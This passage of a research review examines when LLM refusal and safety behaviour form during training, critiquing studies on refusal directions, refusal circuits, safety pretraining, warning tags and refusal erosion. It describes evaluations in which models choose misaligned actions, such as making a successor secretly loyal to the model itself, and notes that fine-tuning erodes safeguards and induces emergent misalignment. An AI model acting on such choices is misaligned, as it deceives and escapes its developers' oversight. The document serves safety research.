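The most detailed evidence that refusal is built anew comes from a September 2026 paper by Reblitz-Richardson, who followed the 7B Olmo 3 through 25 checkpoints across pretraining and post-training. He made three moral directions by contrasting moral with neutral text, one each from short stories, fables and everyday ethical statements. The directions' cosine similarity to their form in the finished base model was 0.869 by step 1,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity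 of 0.757, and DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed them after that.

To find a direction for refusal, he compared the finished assistant's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, measured at the last token before its reply begins. He found the base model's nearest counterpart by contrasting harmful and harmless requests in the same way. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.155.

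Whether 0.155 is small depends on what unrelated directions would score:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two random directions, on average | 0.012 |
| Level that 95% of random directions stay below, when drawn to match the model's activations | 0.070 |
| Base model's counterpart and finished refusal direction | 0.155 |
| Threshold for calling the direction inherited | 0.50 |
| Moral directions before and after SFT | 0.757 |

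The first baseline assumes that activations spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. In a real model they spread unevenly, so the second baseline draws random directions with the same unevenness. The measured similarity is about twice the second baseline, so the base model contains something related to the later refusal direction. But the two directions are still about 81 degrees apart.

Measurement noise doesn't explain the low figure, because both directions had a reliability of 0.99 when Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split his 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half. Unlike the base model's counterpart, the finished refusal direction also lies in a part of the activation space where the assistant's activations vary very little. Both findings suggest that post-training added something new.

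The paper's main contrast, 0.999 for morality against 0.155 for refusal, exaggerates the difference. The first number comes from comparing base-model checkpoints with one another, and the second from comparing a base model with an assistant. When the moral directions were also compared between a base model and an assistant, they scored 0.757, which is a fairer number to set against 0.155 and still far above it.

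He also checked whether the base model's counterpart was gradually turning into the refusal direction. Over 13 late checkpoints, its similarity to the finished direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1. However, all 13 checkpoints come from the long-text stage at the end of training, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens. They make a late convergence unlikely but don't show what happened during the trillions of tokens before that stage.

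A more serious problem is that the moral and refusal directions come from different places. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a token in the chat format that post-training teaches the model to treat as the start of its reply. Any direction measured at that token might change a great deal, whether or not it concerned safety. As with the harm directions, a comparison with unrelated subjects would show how much of the change is specific to refusal.

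The base model's direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones regardless of how the model responds to them, so it may not represent the model's own refusals either. The figure of 0.155 could therefore be a comparison of harm recognition in the base model with refusal in the other model.

### Perfect probes and moral understanding

A linear probe separated moral from neutral text with 100 percent accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, which is partly why Reblitz-Richardson describes moral comprehension as native to pretraining. That conclusion is too strong for this test, because the probe was already perfect at 4.2 billion tokens, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that Olmo 3 could not yet write coherent continuations.

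The labels are a further problem because they separate moral subject matter from other subject matter rather than right from wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, the moral sentence is about a shopper who returns extra change and the neutral one is about a shopper who counts it. In another, the moral text is about a greedy dog that loses its bone. Kindness and greed are both labeled moral, so a probe can succeed without telling them apart.

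Scores are lower on harder tests. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the moral directions depended on exact wording. The directions classified between 67 and 97 percent of the original texts correctly, depending on the dataset, and did at least as well on paraphrases, which is good evidence that they don't rely on memorised sentences. When asked to judge 48 scenarios itself, the finished assistant was right 75 percent of the time. In his earlier work on the 1B OLMo-2, probes for moral meaning in context also levelled off well below 100 percent.

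The perfect score therefore shows only that moral subject matter is readable very early, not that comprehension is deep while refusal is shallow.

### Refusal directions in other models

Work on other model families supports part of the Olmo 3 result. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth direction barely changed. Probes trained on the base model classified statements in the post-trained model about as accurately as the post-trained model's own probes, with differences of less than four percentage points. The refusal directions of the base and post-trained models, by contrast, had very little in common.

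They also steered the models towards refusal on harmless prompts, which each model normally answered:

| Model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Finished assistant | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction generally doesn't transfer. It didn't transfer to the finished assistant, but it made the SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless prompts. The two models were post-trained separately, the SFT model by the Tülu 3 project and the assistant by Meta, so the amount a model inherits may depend on the particular post-training.

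The first row also suggests that base models have some machinery for refusal. Adding a direction made from the base model's own activations raised its refusal rate from 1 to 59 percent. The later layers could already turn that direction into a refusal, even though the direction changed afterwards.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the 1B OLMo-2 on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and he found no direction that noticeably influenced whether it did. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt and had a direction that influenced refusal. That direction remained closely aligned with its final form through DPO and reinforcement learning.

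One would expect this if SFT created the direction. But the method has little to detect in a model that almost never refuses, so it could have missed a weak precursor. Labunets also cautions that the released checkpoints differ in data, objectives and training history, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

### Circuits that refuse

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for inheritance, based on a model's components instead of its directions. It defines a refusal circuit as a small set of components that can produce refusals on their own. The components are neurons in the feed-forward layers, each of which computes one number from its inputs.

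To find a circuit, they froze the weights and gave every neuron an on/off switch. An optimiser searched for a small set of neurons that was enough for the model to keep refusing harmful requests with the other feed-forward neurons switched off. They did this for models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using 100 training prompts each time. The resulting circuits contained less than 1 percent of each model's parameters.

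On 50 harmful prompts from another dataset, the intact Llama, Qwen and Mistral models refused about 48, 35 and 16 percent, respectively, while the circuits refused all 50. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that base models already contain weak refusal circuits that safety training could build on.

The result is less decisive than it looks because the search selected neurons to produce refusals, so its success partly reflects what an optimiser can achieve with roughly a million switches. The circuits also weren't fully isolated, because the attention layers stayed on. The paper reports the isolated circuits' behaviour only on harmful prompts, where a circuit that answered everything with an apology would also have scored 100 percent. Testing the circuits on harmless requests would show whether they refuse those too, and running the same search on a model with random weights would show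 how much the optimiser contributes.

Only two of the three models are clearly base models, since the appendix lists the Mistral model as the instruction-tuned version. The search also presented prompts in each model's chat format, which may encourage even a base model to imitate an assistant. The models' ordinary refusals did depend on the neurons in the circuits, but interfering with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons also cut Qwen's refusal rate, from 61 to 23 percent. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from general disruption.

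Yu and colleagues ran one test that bears more directly on inheritance. If safety training builds on the base model's circuit, then updating only those neurons should work better than updating the same number chosen at random. It did. The table gives the share of harmful prompts on which the models complied, averaged over four runs for the two kinds of training:

| Model | Before safety training | Training random neurons | Training the circuit |
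|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| Mistral | 40% | 13% | 5% |

Safety training evidently works well when applied to the circuit. But the search and this training used the same collection of refusals, which gave the chosen neurons an advantage. The middle column also supports the rival account, because training neurons that the search had not selected still removed much of the harmful compliance. A model can therefore learn to refuse without relying on changes to that circuit.

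### How much of the circuit survives

To see whether the circuit persisted, Yu and colleagues gave the Llama base model safety training and extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between the base model's circuit and those after several early steps of safety training was about 0.60. Two circuits of 100 neurons each would have that similarity if they shared 75 neurons, out of 125 distinct neurons in total. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the similarity started at 0.98 and gradually fell to 0.78.

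These numbers don't necessarily indicate considerable inheritance, because each model contains more than one such circuit. When the researchers ran independent searches at the same checkpoint, the circuits they found had an average similarity of just 0.26, which corresponds to sharing about 41 neurons out of 100 in the example above.

The similarity across checkpoints was higher because each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint, and a search tends to stay near its starting circuit if that circuit still works. The similarity of 0.60 shows that a working circuit could be found fairly close to the original, not that the model had kept 60 percent of its refusal circuit. A search started from an arbitrary set of neurons would give a useful comparison.

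### Why directions and circuits can disagree

The similarity of 0.60 for circuits is compatible with the 0.155 for directions because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. A circuit is a list of neurons, whereas a direction describes their combined effect on the activations.

A hypothetical model has two refusal neurons, A and B, that push the activations along separate axes. Before safety training, a harmful request activates A at strength 10 and B at strength 1, which gives the direction (10, 1). After safety training, the strengths are reversed and the direction is (1, 10). The circuits before and after training contain the same two neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but the cosine similarity of the directions is about 0.20.

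Conversely, two models can have identical directions even if their circuits have nothing in common. For example, if neurons C and D both push along the first axis, one model might use C and the other D. The low overlap between independent searches suggests that real models have this kind of redundancy.

The two studies also compare different stretches of training. Reblitz-Richardson compared the base model with an assistant after all of post-training, while Yu and colleagues compared it with checkpoints from early in safety training. Some of the base model's mechanisms could survive early safety training and change later. Measuring both circuits and directions in the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, from pretraining through post-training, would be a much better test than comparing the two published numbers.

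### A new decision that uses older knowledge

The accounts are easier to reconcile if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. Tsatsos found that base models already represent something about harm beyond vocabulary. Safety training could then add the decision to refuse, which would depend on that existing representation.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in the finished Olmo 3 assistant. He took pairs of closely matched requests, such as help with embezzling funds and help with managing them honestly, and copied activations from one request to the other. He then copied only 1 to 16 moral directions and measured how much of the effect of unrestricted copying remained. For moral judgement, the share rose from 5 to 66 percent as he added directions. For refusal, it reached 27 percent with three directions and then stopped growing, while copying a single harm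 direction gave 33 percent.

Refusal in Olmo 3 thus seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, not on everything the model represents about morality. The evidence is limited, since the refusal test used 42 pairs and the confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgement included zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions at a comparable layer accounted for 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement. A refusal decision may therefore draw on different knowledge in different model families, even if safety training builds part of that decision in each.

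Refusal is easier to remove from a model than knowledge of harm. This is consistent with safety training adding a simple decision to refuse that draws on knowledge from pretraining, but a small refusal circuit inherited from the base model could be just as easy to remove.

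## Experiments on when to add safety data

Checkpoints from a single training run can show that OLMo-2 separated moral from neutral words after 2.1 billion tokens, but not whether safety material added at that point would work better than the same material added a trillion tokens later. Answering that requires comparing runs that add the material at different times. The point at which a concept appears is also not an obvious time to start adding safety material, because the material might itself teach the concept.

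To learn what an intervention does, researchers have to train models that differ in that intervention and as little else as possible, which is expensive. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 32 high-end processors for six or seven days to train each 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours, or roughly $35,000. Researchers can save money by branching several versions from one checkpoint, but they can rarely afford to repeat a run to measure how much results vary by chance.

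### Safety pretraining

Sam and colleagues took their interventions from an earlier project by many of the same researchers. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to make a model safer before any post-training. Two classifiers scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score to decide what to do with each document:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. One web page showed a postcard of a lynching. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.
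- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles with a moral lesson.
- In unsafe text that they left in its original form, they inserted a special warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5 percent of the text's length.

Ordinary decoding picks each token from among the most probable ones. SafeBeam, the researchers' decoding method, also uses the warning tag. It generates several possible replies at once and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each. If four partial replies have tag probabilities of 1, 2, 30 and 60 percent, SafeBeam drops the last two and continues with the more probable reply of the first two.

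Maini and colleagues measured how often each model produced harmful content in response to harmful prompts. They tested the base models on unfinished harmful texts, then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This last step is called benign fine-tuning because the data are unrelated to harm, but such training often weakens a model's safeguards.

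| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, the three models looked almost equally safe, but a difference appeared with the mathematics problems. The paper describes the increase in the safety-pretrained models as marginal, which is accurate only with SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the rate rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent. About half of the headline reduction, from 38.8 to 8.3 percent, therefore depends on SafeBeam, a decoding method that whoever runs the model must choose to use.

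The safety-pretrained model did about as well as the standard one on nine general benchmarks. It was also at least as helpful on 300 harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Maini and colleagues then built up the data in steps. All the rates below are from ordinary decoding after mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
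| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Training on the safest documents alone made the final model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Filtering out hazardous facts had a different aim, which was to keep the model from learning what it would need to answer. The five-point gap comes from a single pair of models, though, so it is weak evidence that safe-only data does harm and better evidence that it brings no large benefit.

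The paper also says that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but its chart shows a gain of 2.1 points from them, compared with 10.2 from rewriting and 8.5 from refusals. The text gives a lower final rate than the chart, 20.0 percent, but the gain from moral lessons would still be the smallest of the three.

One comparison in the paper concerns timing. After mathematics fine-tuning, the model that saw warning tags during pretraining gave harmful responses about 8 percent of the time, while a model that first saw them during instruction tuning did so about 30 percent of the time. But the second model had standard pretraining, so it seems to have missed the rewritten text and the refusals as well as the early tags. The gap therefore can't be attributed entirely to the timing of the tags.

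### Four start times

Sam and colleagues varied when safety measures were introduced in 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 600 billion tokens. All the models began with safe-only text and switched to the full set of safety measures at different points, except one that never switched.

| Start of safety measures | Safe-only text first | Text with safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
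| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion |
| Never | 600 billion | None |

They tested the models at the same three stages as Maini and colleagues, and added a test with prompts that an algorithm had optimised to make each model comply. The paper plots the harmful-response rates as curves without printing the values, so the order of the start times is clearer than the size of the differences. This table shows which start was safest:

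| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20%, with 0% close | 0% |
| Optimised attack prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. Differences after instruction tuning were small, on a chart that covers only 0 to 6 percent. The clearest effects again appeared after mathematics fine-tuning, on a chart that runs to 60 percent. The earlier paper gives a rough idea of their size because it tested the two extremes, safety measures from the start and safe text only. With ordinary decoding, those models gave harmful responses 23.0 and 43.8 percent of the time, respectively.

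Adding safety data early did not make the models noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. With ordinary decoding, models that started receiving it at 0 or 20 percent of pretraining complied with harmless Alpaca requests slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more unnecessary refusals, but more helpful answers when the models complied.

Sam and colleagues conclude that developers should introduce safety measures early. Their results support starting well before the end of pretraining, but with ordinary decoding, starting at 20 percent worked at least as well as starting at zero. "Early" here is also later than the onsets in the checkpoint studies. By 120 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had long since separated moral words from neutral ones, and Olmo 3 could already be steered towards evil.

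### Why the best start depends on decoding

SafeBeam works only if the model can reliably predict the warning tag. A model given safety data from the start of pretraining trains on tagged text for the whole run and gets the most examples linking the tag to unsafe content. This probably explains why SafeBeam did best with the earliest start in three of the four tests.

Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tag to choose between replies, so the extra practice with the tag helps little. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may develop more durable safeguards if it first learns from general, safe text. Another possible reason is that tagged text is still harmful. A model that starts at zero learns to predict harmful passages for 600 billion tokens instead of 240 billion, and with ordinary decoding nothing filters out the harmful text it learned to write.

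Neither account fits the test with optimised prompts. In that test, SafeBeam was much more robust in models whose safety data was added 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining than in the model that had it from the start, which surprised the researchers. The attack may exploit something that the other tests don't measure, or the result may be specific to one of the models. The error bands for ordinary decoding come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

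### Later also means less

A model that gets text with safety measures only from 60 percent of the way through pretraining trains on 240 billion tokens of it, 40 percent as many as a model that gets it from the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the number of tokens of each kind, so the starting point, the amount of safety material and the amount of safe-only text all change together in their experiment.

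This matters most for the results that favour an early start. SafeBeam may have done best in the zero-percent model because the tags came early or because there were more of them. If only the amount matters, a developer could start late and use more tagged text per billion tokens.

The results that favour a delay are harder to explain by the amount of safety data, because the delayed models did better despite training on fewer refusals and rewritten documents. But they also trained on more safe-only text and less tagged harmful text, and either could be why they did better.

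The experiment also can't show whether early exposure has a lasting effect by itself or whether the safety measures must continue throughout pretraining. Once the measures began, they continued until the end, so all three models received them during the last 240 billion tokens.

A fairer test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and the same number of tagged tokens, but at different points in the run. A researcher would then have to decide whether to keep their density constant, since 50 billion tokens spread over a whole run make up a much smaller share of each batch than 50 billion packed into the last tenth.

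### What the probes add

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe web text from unsafe text, using 500 examples of each and the final layer's activations at the last token. In models trained without warning tags, adding safety data earlier made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate. The effect was much larger with tags, and the two kinds were easiest to separate in the model that had tags from the start. The first and middle layers showed similar trends.

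Early intervention does change how a model represents harm, as the paper argues, but the tags nearly guarantee this result. A model trained to predict a warning tag in unsafe text must have final-layer activations that distinguish text likely to contain the tag. The probe's labels also came from the same kind of safety score that determined which texts received tags, so the probe may mainly detect how well the model has learned to predict the tag. The slight improvement without tags is more informative about harm in general, though the amount of safety text also differed in that comparison.

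### Text about aligned and misaligned AI

Both papers used safety material about harmful subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a team led by the Cambridge group Geodesic Research asked instead whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has read about AI systems. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might draw on stories about film villains and warnings about deceptive machines in its training text. The team calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

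The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. They used unfiltered data for one model. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent machines in negative terms, about 9 percent of pretraining text. For two more, they kept the unfiltered data and added machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

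The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The model must choose one of two lettered answers, and the team averaged its choices over eight ways of presenting each question, with the options in both orders.

The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of cases. Filtering lowered this to 31 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. Documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent.

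The machine-written documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The figures above come from these questions, so the model had already seen similar situations in training. The team kept the other 1,503 questions out of the document-writing process. On those, good examples still lowered the misaligned share from 40 to 6 percent, filtering lowered it to 22 percent, and bad examples made no difference.

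The effect of good examples therefore extends to new situations, but perhaps not very far. The team also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about AI systems facing decisions like those in the test. They suggest that much of the difference may come from how similar the documents were to the test questions.

Because the test forces a choice between two actions, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model's 45 percent is therefore close to chance and doesn't show that it preferred to misbehave. The test also can't show whether a model that picks the aligned action would act the same way over a long task with tools. The team chose this format because models of this size are not capable enough for more realistic tests.

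The filtering result is relevant to O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. In this experiment, filtering shifted a tendency by 14 points in the base model but by only 4 points, from 35 to 31 percent, after post-training. Adding good examples had a much bigger effect at both stages.

### Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

The team then varied when it trained the models on the machine-written documents. Some models were trained on them throughout, and others only during midtraining, the last 9 percent of training. A third group finished midtraining normally and then trained on another 1 billion tokens, half of them machine-written. The paper calls this the final 1 percent of training, although 1 billion tokens is closer to 0.2 percent of the total.

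All models went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the questions the documents covered. The post-trained models received no description of their role.

| Documents about AI | When | Machine-written tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
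| Well-behaved | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, documents seen later in training had a larger effect, whether they were good or bad. This fits Bordt and Pawelczyk's finding that text from late in training affects the final model more.

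Post-training removed much of the advantage of adding good examples late. The model that saw them at the very end rose from 0.9 to 15.2 percent, while the one that saw them throughout rose from 9.2 to 13.2 percent. The team attributes such increases to the post-training data, which covered harmful requests from users but contained little about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

The difference between 13.2 and 15.2 percent is too small to show that adding documents throughout training is better. It is only slightly larger than the uncertainty from the eight question formats, and the team trained one model for each condition, so the variation between runs is unknown. When the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the percentages were nearly equal, at 9.3 and 9.4.

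In this experiment, unlike the one on start times, the late condition did about as well as training throughout, even though the model trained throughout had seen 11 times as many machine-written tokens. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the measured benefit with about 1 billion tokens of extra training.

Midtraining and the extra stage used the same 500 million machine-written tokens, so the amount of this data can't explain the difference in their results. The extra stage did nine points better after post-training. But those tokens made up half of the text in the extra stage and only 1 percent in midtraining, and the extra stage raised the learning rate after midtraining had reduced it to zero. The higher proportion of these tokens or the change in learning rate could explain the result as well as timing.

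The results for bad examples are stranger, and the team can't fully explain them. A model that saw bad examples throughout training behaved better after post-training than the model that had seen none of these documents (26.9 against 34.9 percent). The team compares this with the Harvard finding that toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to correct. But the same kind of text made the post-trained model worse when it was seen only late in training. The model with bad examples throughout had already improved sharply in the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same.

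General ability was modestly lower with the added documents. Across seven benchmarks, the post-trained model without added documents averaged 49 percent, the models with good examples added late averaged 47 percent, and the one with good examples throughout averaged 45 percent. That last model lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, ARC-Easy and PIQA. One run per condition is too few to tell how much of this is chance.

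For comparison, the finished 7B Olmo 3 assistant, trained without any of the machine-written documents, chose the misaligned action in 15.2 percent of cases on the same questions. It had far more pretraining and fuller post-training than the team's models. Adding documents about AI may help less when a developer already does extensive post-training.

### Further training and emergent misalignment

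The team also tested whether the effect survived harmless fine-tuning, the step that had revealed differences between the models in the safety-pretraining studies. They trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed near its level at the end of post-training. This result does not show that text about AI gives stronger protection than refusals and rewritten documents, because choosing a multiple-choice answer is a different test from responding to a harmful request.

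Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Every dataset made all four models broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently reduced the effect. The documents had changed which action the model usually chose, but they didn't make it noticeably more resistant to later training that pushed the other way.

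### Safety verdicts inside the text

Another approach leaves the pretraining text unchanged and adds judgments about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. About every 100 words, they inserted a small safety classifier's short verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe: violent". After an unsafe verdict, they added an end-of-text marker to teach the model to stop. They also used these verdicts, which they call safety reflections, in post-training so that the assistant checks its own answer as it writes.

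Li and colleagues argue that removing or rewriting unsafe text can't be enough, because a model may work out harmful answers from safe facts. For example, a model that has read a warning that the grey lantern mushroom causes liver failure could later answer someone who wants to poison a guest and asks which mushroom causes liver failure. To test this, they built a small artificial world of drugs and effects. When they removed every text that answered the harmful form of the question, the model still gave harmful answers in 43 percent of tests after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of harmful effects solved that problem but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 percent. With reflections, harmful answers fell to 2 percent and accuracy was 75 percent.

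This may help explain why safe-only pretraining did poorly in the two earlier studies, but the artificial world is very simple and the model trained on it had only 135 million parameters.

To test timing, researchers compared the full method, which uses reflections in both pretraining and post-training, with a model that had reflections only in post-training. The model trained with the full method recognised 91 percent of unsafe responses, against 80 percent for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both held up under harmless fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data were harmful, the post-training-only model quickly stopped reflecting, while the other continued for longer.

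Those fine-tuning results assume that a company controls the fine-tuning and can mix in some of its own safety examples. Without those examples and a related safeguard, the full method's rate of harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7 to 79.5 percent. The method is therefore little help for models with public weights.

In tests on models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, larger models given reflections only in post-training caught up quickly in recognising unsafe text. Li and colleagues suggest that a large model might need reflections only in the later part of pretraining, but they did not test this.

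### What each study means by timing

| Study | Earlier condition | Later condition | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Warning tags from pretraining onwards | Tags only in instruction tuning | Number of tags; probably the rewritten text and refusals |
| Sam and colleagues | All measures from the start | Same measures from 20% or 60% | Amount of safety, safe-only and tagged text |
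| *Alignment Pretraining* | Documents about AI throughout | Documents only in midtraining or an extra stage | Amount and density of documents; learning rate |
| Li and colleagues | Reflections in pretraining and post-training | Reflections only in post-training | Number and variety of reflections |

The studies can give opposite advice without contradicting one another because they define "late" differently. Sam and colleagues started adding safety data no later than 60 percent of the way through pretraining, while the late conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* began after at least 91 percent. Two of the studies treat post-training as the late option, and in those the late model may have been trained on thousands of times less safety material than the early one.

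The experiments also measure different outcomes. A small amount of training on documents about AI can change which of two described actions a model chooses, perhaps because the model mainly has to learn what an AI assistant is expected to do. Predicting a warning tag across every kind of harmful text, or judging each passage as it is written, requires training on many more examples. That would favour a longer period of training, though not necessarily from the start of pretraining.

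In every experiment, the early condition had more safety data than at least one of the late conditions. The comparison between midtraining and the extra stage came closest to being controlled, and it favoured the later position, but it used only one model for each. None of these experiments compared starting points within the first 100 billion tokens, where most of the onsets in the checkpoint studies occur.

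## How a model's pretraining history affects later safety tuning

The experiments on start times judged models by how they behaved once training was over. Developers also have to decide, partway through, whether a checkpoint is ready for safety tuning. Readiness can mean three things, and researchers can measure each of them:

- how much of a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a fixed amount of tuning adds;
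- how much of that behaviour remains after further training;
- how much general ability the tuning costs, and how many harmless requests the model starts to refuse.

A checkpoint can be easy to tune for safety but lose much of that tuning in later training. Suppose two checkpoints both refuse 90 percent of harmful requests after the same supervised fine-tuning. The developer then trains both to be more helpful, and one still refuses 80 percent while the other refuses only 50 percent.

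### Six endings for one checkpoint

In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AI changed which actions a model chose, even when the documents came at the very end of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether the last text a model trains on before SFT also changes how it responds to later tuning. They made six copies of the 1B OLMo-2 checkpoint at 49 billion tokens and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, a stretch they call the final window.

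All six copies, or branches, then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen mainly for helpfulness. The SFT examples included refusals, so the experiment doesn't depend on whether the base model already had a refusal mechanism. The researchers measured refusal on harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest before and after DPO.

| Text in the final window | Refusal lost during DPO, compared with the web-text branch |
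|---|---|
| Educational web pages | Baseline |
| Web pages chosen by a different filter | No less |
| Discussions of AI values and rules for models | About the same overall |
| Harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them | Less on all three tests |
| Mathematical web pages | No less |
| Machine-written educational text | Clearly less on XSTest, little difference on AdvBench |

The text about values and rules contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copying those phrases doesn't explain the result.

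### Refusal erosion and protection

Two branches can end with different refusal rates because one started higher or because one lost less. To separate these, Lu and colleagues define two quantities:

Erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

Protection = erosion in the web-text branch − erosion in the other branch

They also tuned the original checkpoint without any final window. The last column below follows from the other two.

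| Branch | Refused after SFT | Erosion | Refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final window | 87.6% | 37.8 points | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 points | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points | 64.2% |

The safety text provided 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points of protection. The safety-text branch started 1.3 points below the web-text branch and finished 6.9 points above it. Most of the average comes from XSTest, where protection was 16.2 points, compared with 5.2 on BeaverTails and 3.3 on AdvBench.

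The paper describes the six branches as nearly identical after SFT. The differences were small, but a joint test of all six gave *F* = 3.3, just above the usual threshold for significance (about 3.1 with three runs per branch). The claim that protection is specific to safety text is also weakly supported, because after DPO the branch trained on machine-written educational text did not differ significantly from the safety branch. The three runs per branch repeated only SFT and DPO, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the final window.

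### Reversing the order

In the experiments on start times, the models that got safety data earlier usually also got more of it. To separate the effect of timing from that of amount, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same block of 500 million tokens of safety text and the same block of 500 million tokens of filtered web pages, but with the blocks in opposite orders.

| Test | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
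|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The branch that saw the safety text first lost about as much refusal as the branches that saw none. This is good evidence that order matters within the last billion tokens. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer spread the safety text throughout pretraining, because here a solid block of other text came afterward and could have overwritten it.

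### Other kinds of later training

The researchers repeated the comparison between web text and safety text using different preference data, using reinforcement learning, and on a Pythia model forked at about 50 billion tokens.

| Model and later training | Web-text erosion | Safety-text erosion | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
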